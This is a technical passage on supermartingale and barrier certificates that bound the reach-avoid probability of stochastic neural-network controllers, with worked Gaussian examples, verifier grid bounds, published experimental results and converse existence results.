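The Gaussian example breaks the condition for another reason. Its next state is $(1+w)x + e + v$, and $|1+w|$ is unbounded when $w$ is Gaussian. If the controller rejects weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, $w$ stays between $-0.8$ and $-0.2$, so the constant is 0.8. The resulting bound applies to the controller with the rejection rule.

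### Adding random weights to the policy intervals

A verifier can also include weight uncertainty in the policy's intervals. Suppose the controller draws one of finitely many networks at each step, choosing network $i$ with probability $\omega_i$. Bacci and Parker's optimisation gives bounds $\pi_L^i(a)$ and $\pi_U^i(a)$ for each network, so the average policy takes action $a$ with probability between $\sum_i \omega_i \pi_L^i(a)$ and $\sum_i \omega_i \pi_U^i(a)$. The two-stage calculation then works as before. For continuous weight distributions, the verifier uses boxes of weights and adds the probability outside the boxes to the upper bound. Interval propagation still works, but mixed-integer linear programming no longer applies directly because the constraints would contain products of unknown weights and unknown inputs.

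If the controller keeps the first network it draws, the verifier should instead average the final bounds of the separate networks. The best cruise control bound took 152 minutes, so at that rate 20 networks would take about 50 hours on the same computer, before accounting for plant noise.

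## Supermartingale certificates over the joint noise

Backward recursion and interval abstractions compute a separate bound for every cell of the state space and need more computation as the horizon grows. A supermartingale certificate instead uses a single function $V$ of the state. If the expected value of $V$ falls at every step until the run reaches the goal, and $V$ is large on unsafe states, then $V$ gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability with no time limit. Sampled actions and random weights change only the expected value, so the proof also covers them, and the main difficulty is computing that value.

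### The conditions on the function

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function $V$ that meets four conditions for some numbers $\lambda > 1$ and $\varepsilon > 0$:

- $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
- $V(x) \le 1$ in every starting state.
- $V(x) \ge \lambda$ in every unsafe state.
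- In every state outside the goal where $V(x) \le \lambda$, the expected value of $V$ at the next state is at most $V(x) - \varepsilon$.

A run therefore becomes unsafe only if $V$ rises from at most 1 to at least $\lambda$, although $V$ tends to fall. This gives a lower bound of $1 - 1/\lambda$ on the reach-avoid probability.

For the vehicle crossing the road, let $V$ be 0 on the far side, 1 while the vehicle waits and $\lambda$ after a crash. While the vehicle waits, the expected next value of $V$ is $0.40 + 0.02\lambda$, which is below 1 whenever $\lambda < 30$. The bound $1 - 1/\lambda$ can therefore get arbitrarily close to $1 - 1/30 \approx 0.967$, the exact reach-avoid probability without a time limit.

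The same function reproduces the worst-case figures for this example. If an adversary picks the speed without seeing the ice, going fast gives an expected next value of $0.1\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be below 10 and the bound approaches 0.90. If the adversary sees the ice first, the expected next value is $0.45 + 0.1\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be below 5.5 and the bound approaches 0.818.

### Deriving the bound

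The proof follows a sequence $X_k$ that equals $V(x_k)$ while the run is in progress. If the run enters the goal, $X$ becomes 0 and stays there. If $V$ reaches $\lambda$ first, $X$ becomes $\lambda$ and stays there. Neither replacement can raise the value, so before the run ends

$$\mathbb E[X_{k+1} \mid x_k] \;\le\; \mathbb E[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \;\le\; X_k - \varepsilon.$$

The sequence $X$ is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value. Its expected value at any step $n$ is therefore at most its starting value, which is at most 1. Let $T$ be the first step at which $X$ equals $\lambda$. The expected value at step $n$ is also at least $\lambda \Pr[T \le n]$, because $X$ is never negative and stays at $\lambda$ after reaching it. Hence $\Pr[T \le n] \le 1/\lambda$ for every $n$. An unsafe state has $V \ge \lambda$, so the probability of ever entering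 one before the goal is at most $1/\lambda$.

Requiring $\varepsilon$ to be positive rules out a parked vehicle, which would otherwise pass this part of the argument. Every step before the end lowers the expected value of $X$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and $X$ cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$. The printed proof omits the division by $\varepsilon$, but this does not affect the conclusion. Every run therefore ends with probability one, and any run that ends without reaching $\lambda$ must have reached the goal.

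If there is no goal set and $\varepsilon = 0$, the conditions become those of a stochastic barrier function, an older certificate due to Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas. Such a function bounds the probability of staying safe but gives no guarantee of reaching a goal.

### Averaging over all the noise at once

The proof uses the loop's randomness only through the expected value of $V$ at the next state. When the controller samples its actions and redraws its weights at every step, that expectation is

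$$\mathbb E\big[V(F(x,\xi))\big] = \int V(x')\,K(dx' \mid x), \qquad \xi = (w,r,v),$$

where $K$ is the combined kernel. A certificate for this average covers all three sources.

In the Gaussian example, let the starting states be $|x| \le 1$, the goal $|x| \le 0.75$ and the unsafe set $|x| \ge 4$. Take $V(x) = x^2$. The next state has mean $0.5x$ and variance $0.01x^2 + 0.25$, so

$$\mathbb E[V(x')] = 0.25x^2 + 0.01x^2 + 0.25 = 0.26x^2 + 0.25.$$

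The expected fall in $V$ per step is $0.74x^2 - 0.25$, which is at least 0.166 everywhere outside the goal. Since $V$ is at most 1 at the start and at least 16 on unsafe states, the reach-avoid probability is at least $1 - 1/16 = 0.9375$. The expected number of steps is at most $1/0.166$, or about 6.

The true probability is much closer to 1. To jump from 1 to 4 in a single step, for example, the noise would have to be almost seven standard deviations from its mean. A function that grows faster gives a better bound. With $V(x) = (x^2 + x^4)/2$, the expected fall is

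$$\tfrac12\big(0.9222x^4 + 0.35x^2 - 0.4375\big),$$

which is at least 0.025 outside the goal. This function is still at most 1 on the starting states, but it is at least 136 on the unsafe ones, so the bound rises to 0.993. Using $x^4$ alone would fail, because its expected value rises for $|x|$ between 0.75 and 0.84.

The next table shows what happens to $V = x^2$ when the verifier treats some sources as worst-case disturbances within three standard deviations. In the table, $d = |x|$.

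| Sources treated as a worst case | Largest expected next value | Expected value falls when $d$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.26d^2 + 0.25$ | 0.58 |
| Action noise | $0.26d^2 + 0.9d + 0.97$ | 1.90 |
| Action noise and weight | $0.64d^2 + 1.44d + 0.97$ | 4.59 |
| Action noise, weight and plant | $(0.8d + 2.1)^2$ | 10.5 |

If action noise of up to 0.9 in either direction is treated as worst-case, the condition fails between 0.75 and 1.90, so $V = x^2$ gives no bound for this goal. A more complex function might still work, because the remaining noise would eventually carry most runs into the goal. The verifier would also have to account for action noise outside the interval, which has probability 0.0027 at each step. Without a time limit, this requires a separate bound on how long runs last.

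### Dependent noise and weights that stay fixed

A certificate can remain valid when the controller's noise and the plant's are somewhat dependent. If the action noise and the plant disturbance have correlation $\rho$, the expected next value of $x^2$ is $0.26x^2 + 0.25 + 0.24\rho$. Outside the goal this is below $x^2$ whenever $\rho < 0.69$, so the bound of 0.9375 holds for all such $\rho$, provided the weight draw is independent of both noises. The joint distribution need not be Gaussian, because the expected value of a square depends only on means, variances and correlations. A certificate containing a fourth power would require more information about the joint distribution.

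If the controller draws its weight once and keeps it, the expected value must fall for that weight. The expected next value is $(1+w)^2x^2 + 0.25$, which falls everywhere outside the goal if $|1+w| < 0.745$. A drawn weight satisfies this with probability 0.993, so the bound for this controller is $0.993 \times 0.9375 = 0.931$.

### Checking a neural certificate

For more complicated loops, Žikelić and colleagues represent $V$ as a neural network and train it together with the controller. Training penalises values above 1 on starting states, values below $\lambda$ on unsafe states, and too small a decrease in expected value at sampled states. A separate verifier then tries to prove that the conditions hold everywhere. If it finds a state that violates them, training continues with that state included. The training loss estimates expectations from samples, but the guarantee depends only on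 the verifier.

The last layer of the network keeps $V$ non-negative. The verifier checks the starting and unsafe states by interval propagation over cells. For the expected fall, it uses a grid in which every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point $\tilde x$, and checks that

$$\mathbb E\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),v))\big] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

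Here $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of $V$, the plant and the policy. Moving a distance $\tau$ from the grid point changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$ and the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The expected value of $V$ then changes by at most $L_VL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and $V$ at the current state by at most $L_V\tau$. The sum is $\tau K$, so a check at the grid points covers the states between them. Smaller Lipschitz constants allow a coarser grid, so training also penalises large ones.

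The expectation over the noise has no closed form either. The verifier splits the noise space into cells $C_i$, bounds the largest value of $V$ that each cell can produce, and weights it by the cell's probability:

$$\mathbb E\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),v))\big] \;\le\; \sum_i \Pr[v \in C_i]\;\sup_{v \in C_i} V\big(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),v)\big).$$

An appendix to the paper gives this formula with the largest cell volume instead of the probability. This is correct when the noise is uniform over a region of volume 1 that is split into equal cells, but in general the weights must be probabilities, as in the main text.

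The method requires only that the noise have bounded support or independent coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, the verifier can replace each with a uniform random number between 0 and 1, as with the action noise $r$. This works for the joint noise when all its components are independent. However, a cell at the edge of a Gaussian coordinate still contains arbitrarily large values, so $V$ may have no maximum there.

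Žikelić and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the state never leaves a closed, bounded region. Xue (2024) calls this a strong assumption in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, since many systems have no such region. The running example has none because its plant noise is Gaussian. The verifier can instead count every value of $V$ above $\lambda$ as $\lambda$, because the proof stops the run there. An edge cell then adds at most $\lambda$ times its probability.

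In the Gaussian example, all the noise combines into one standard Gaussian number $z$. At $x = 0.75$, the current value of $x^2$ is 0.5625 and its exact expected next value is 0.396, so the condition is true. With 20 cells of width 0.4 between $-4$ and 4, and values capped at 16, the cell bound is 0.514 and the check succeeds. With 10 cells of width 0.8, the bound is 0.664 and the check fails.

With 20 cells, a margin of 0.048 remains for the grid correction. The slope of the capped $V$ is at most 8, and the next state depends on the current one through the factor $1+w$, which averages 0.5. This gives $K = 8 \times (0.5 + 1) = 12$, so about 800 grid points are enough. The formula with separate constants for plant and policy gives $K = 20$ and about 1,350 points, because it ignores that the controller partly cancels $x$.

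This correction bounds a difference of expectations, so it depends on $|1+w|$ only through its average. The Gaussian weight is unbounded, but this causes no problem here, unlike in an interval abstraction estimated from simulated transitions. Similarly, if a Gaussian policy's action is $m(x) + s(x)e$, the verifier can replace $L_\pi$ with $L_m + L_s\,\mathbb E|e|$, where $\mathbb E|e|$ is about 0.8 for a one-dimensional action.

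If a policy has finitely many actions, the verifier doesn't need to divide the action noise into cells, because it can sum over the actions exactly. The policy's action jumps as $r$ changes, but the sum varies smoothly with the state if the action probabilities do. The grid correction must then include how fast those probabilities change with the state.

### The cost of extra noise dimensions

Suppose each noise coordinate needs 20 cells. A two-dimensional plant disturbance then requires $20^2 = 400$ evaluations at every grid point. A one-dimensional Gaussian action raises this to 8,000, and separate noise on steering and throttle raises it to 160,000. A random choice between two speeds instead raises it only to 800.

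If the plant responds linearly to the action and both noises are Gaussian, the verifier can often avoid the extra dimensions by adding the action noise to the plant disturbance.

Splitting the weight space into cells is infeasible for any realistic network. Splitting each of the sliding-puck model's 554 weights and biases into just two intervals would give about $10^{167}$ cells. The verifier therefore first has to reduce the random weights to a distribution over actions, which has far fewer dimensions.

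This reduction is exact if only the last layer's weights are random and they are Gaussian, as in the Gaussian example. For a given state, the earlier layers produce fixed numbers, and the network's output is a sum of these numbers with Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian with a known mean and variance.

Deeper networks need an approximation, such as the one in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*. If its Wasserstein error in the action distribution is at most $\delta$, the expected value of $V$ changes by at most $L_VL_f\delta$. The approximation covers only finitely many inputs, which is enough here because the verifier computes expectations only at grid points.

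Another option is to draw weights, actions and disturbances at random at each grid point and average the capped values of $V$. The number of samples needed then doesn't depend on the number of weights, but the guarantee holds only with some confidence. In the Gaussian example, suppose half of the available fall of 0.166 is set aside for sampling error and the total chance of a wrong certificate must stay below one in a million. Just under 400,000 samples at each grid point are then enough by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded samples.

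### What the experiments found

Žikelić and colleagues tested three tasks with two-dimensional states: steering a linear system, balancing a pendulum, and driving an agent past two obstacles. The noise had a triangular distribution with bounded support. The controller and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 units, and every run had a three-hour limit.

The comparison method first learns a certificate that the goal is reached with probability one, then computes a safety bound from the certificate's values on the unsafe set. The table gives the highest probability that each method certified. For the two columns on the right, the researchers trained the controller for 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100, then tried either to certify it unchanged or to keep adjusting it along with the certificate.

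| Task | Reachability first, safety afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Undertrained controller, fixed | Undertrained controller, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.834 | 0.933 | failed | 0.967 |
| Pendulum | 0.479 | 0.921 | failed | failed |
| Obstacles | failed | 0.904 | failed | 0.809 |

The method can in principle verify a controller trained by someone else, but in these tests it certified only controllers that it could also adjust. The fixed controllers were poorly trained, so they may have been unsafe. On the linear system, the adjusted controller received a better bound than the one with more initial training, which suggests that the figures vary considerably between training runs.

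None of these certificates covers sampled actions. During initial training, the controller added Gaussian noise to its output, with a standard deviation that fell from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 50 rounds. The certified controller always applies the network's output without this noise.

### Longer tasks and a tighter bound

The follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), splits a long task into shorter reach-avoid tasks and multiplies their bounds. The bounds can be multiplied because each stage's goal is the next stage's set of starting states, and each certificate holds from every starting state.

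Žikelić and colleagues also tighten the bound for each stage. The expected value of $V$ must fall to at most $\gamma < 1$ times its current value, and $V$ must stay above some positive number outside the goal. They show that any function that meets the original conditions meets these with $\gamma = 1 - \varepsilon/\lambda$, and that the converse holds for a suitable $\varepsilon$. The new form lets them use $X_k/\gamma^k$, which is still a supermartingale.

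Suppose the state can move at most a distance $\Delta$ per step. Then $V$ cannot rise from 1 to $\lambda$ in fewer than $N = \lfloor(\lambda-1)/(L_V\Delta)\rfloor$ steps, and by that time $X_k/\gamma^k$ would have to be at least $\lambda/\gamma^N$. The bound on the reach-avoid probability therefore becomes

$$1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_V = 5$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, $N$ is 198 and the bound rises from 0.99 to about 0.9986.

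Gaussian noise has no largest step, so this formula gives no improvement in the running example. Part of the idea still applies, because every run needs at least one step to reach an unsafe state. Starting from $|x| \le 1$ outside the goal, the expected value of $x^2$ after one step is at most 0.51. The probability of failure is therefore at most $0.51/16 = 0.032$, which improves the bound from 0.9375 to 0.968.

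The factor $\gamma$ also gives a bound for a finite horizon. In the Gaussian example, $\gamma = 0.26 + 0.25/0.5625 = 0.704$, and $V$ is above 0.5625 outside the goal, so the probability that a run is still in progress after $N$ steps is at most $\gamma^N/0.5625$. Subtracting this from 0.9375 gives a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.884 within 10 steps and 0.936 within 20.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a square of nine rooms, where an agent had to get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. The 2022 method could not certify any controller for the whole task. They applied the new method to moves between individual rooms, with a four-hour limit for each, and certified nine of these moves with probabilities from 0.577 to 0.751.

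The best route used three moves, certified at 0.723, 0.615 and 0.745, for an overall bound of 0.33. The plotted runs along this route never touched a wall, so the bound is probably loose. Small losses compound as in the backward recursion, but once per move instead of once per time step.

### When a certificate exists

If training fails to find a certificate, either the controller is not safe enough or the method has missed a valid one. Converse results show when a certificate must exist. Xue proves several for systems of the form $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\theta_k)$, where the disturbances $\theta_k$ are independent and identically distributed.

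There is a barrier function proving that the system stays in a safe set forever with probability at least $p$ exactly when that bound is true. The function must be non-negative everywhere, at least 1 outside the safe set and at most $1-p$ at the start, and its expected value must not increase inside the safe set. When the bound is true, the exact probability of ever leaving the set has all these properties, so it can serve as the certificate.

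Reach-avoid is harder because of runs that never end. Xue uses a bounded function $v$ that acts as a lower bound on the probability of success. It must satisfy

$$v(x) \le \mathbb E\big[v(f(x,\theta))\big] \text{ in safe states outside the goal}, \qquad v \le 1 \text{ in the goal}, \qquad v \le 0 \text{ outside the safe set}.$$

A value $v(x_0) \ge p$ at the start does not by itself guarantee success with probability at least $p$. For a parked vehicle, $v = 1$ in every safe state satisfies all the conditions, although the vehicle never arrives. Xue therefore assumes that every run either reaches the goal or leaves the safe set in finite time with probability one. Under this assumption, a suitable $v$ exists exactly when the reach-avoid probability is at least $p$. The assumption holds, for example, when the safe set is bounded and the plant has additive Gaussian noise, as in the running example.

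To drop the assumption, Xue multiplies the expected value by a discount factor below 1 at each step, so a run that never reaches the target contributes nothing. The discounted value underestimates the reach-avoid probability but approaches it as the factor approaches 1, so the converse result requires $p$ to be strictly below the true probability.

A reach-avoid supermartingale $V$ gives a function of Xue's kind, $v = 1 - \min(V,\lambda)/\lambda$. The reverse construction works if runs have a bounded expected length. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability of failure from state $x$ and $M(x)$ the expected number of steps left, and set $V = \lambda(\Phi + \eta M)$ for a small $\eta > 0$. The expected value of $V$ falls by exactly $\lambda\eta$ at each step, and the resulting bound $1 - \Phi(x_0) - \eta M(x_0)$ approaches the true probability as $\eta$ shrinks. However, the definition requires a continuous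 function, and this $V$ may jump at the edge of the goal or the unsafe set. Xue's 2026 paper studies continuous barrier functions.

These results mean that the approach itself does not cap the certified probability, whereas the noise boxes in the backward recursion do. The results do not help find the function, and a network of a given size may not be able to represent it.

### Certificates for policies that sample

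None of the certificate methods described here was developed for sampled actions. Both papers by Žikelić and colleagues define the policy as a function from states to actions, as does *Training with Hard Constraints*.

Xue's framework has no separate policy, so the disturbance $\theta$ can be the vector of weights, action noise and plant noise. The converse results then apply to the joint problem without modification, provided that the controller redraws its weights at every step.

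The neural method needs a small change to handle a Gaussian policy. The verifier can treat the mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$ as the controller's output and move the random number $e$ into the disturbance, so that the policy is again a function of the state. The plant receives $m + se$. The computation needs an extra noise dimension for each component of $e$, unless the noises can be added together. It also needs the averaged Lipschitz constant, because a large $e$ amplifies any change in $s$.
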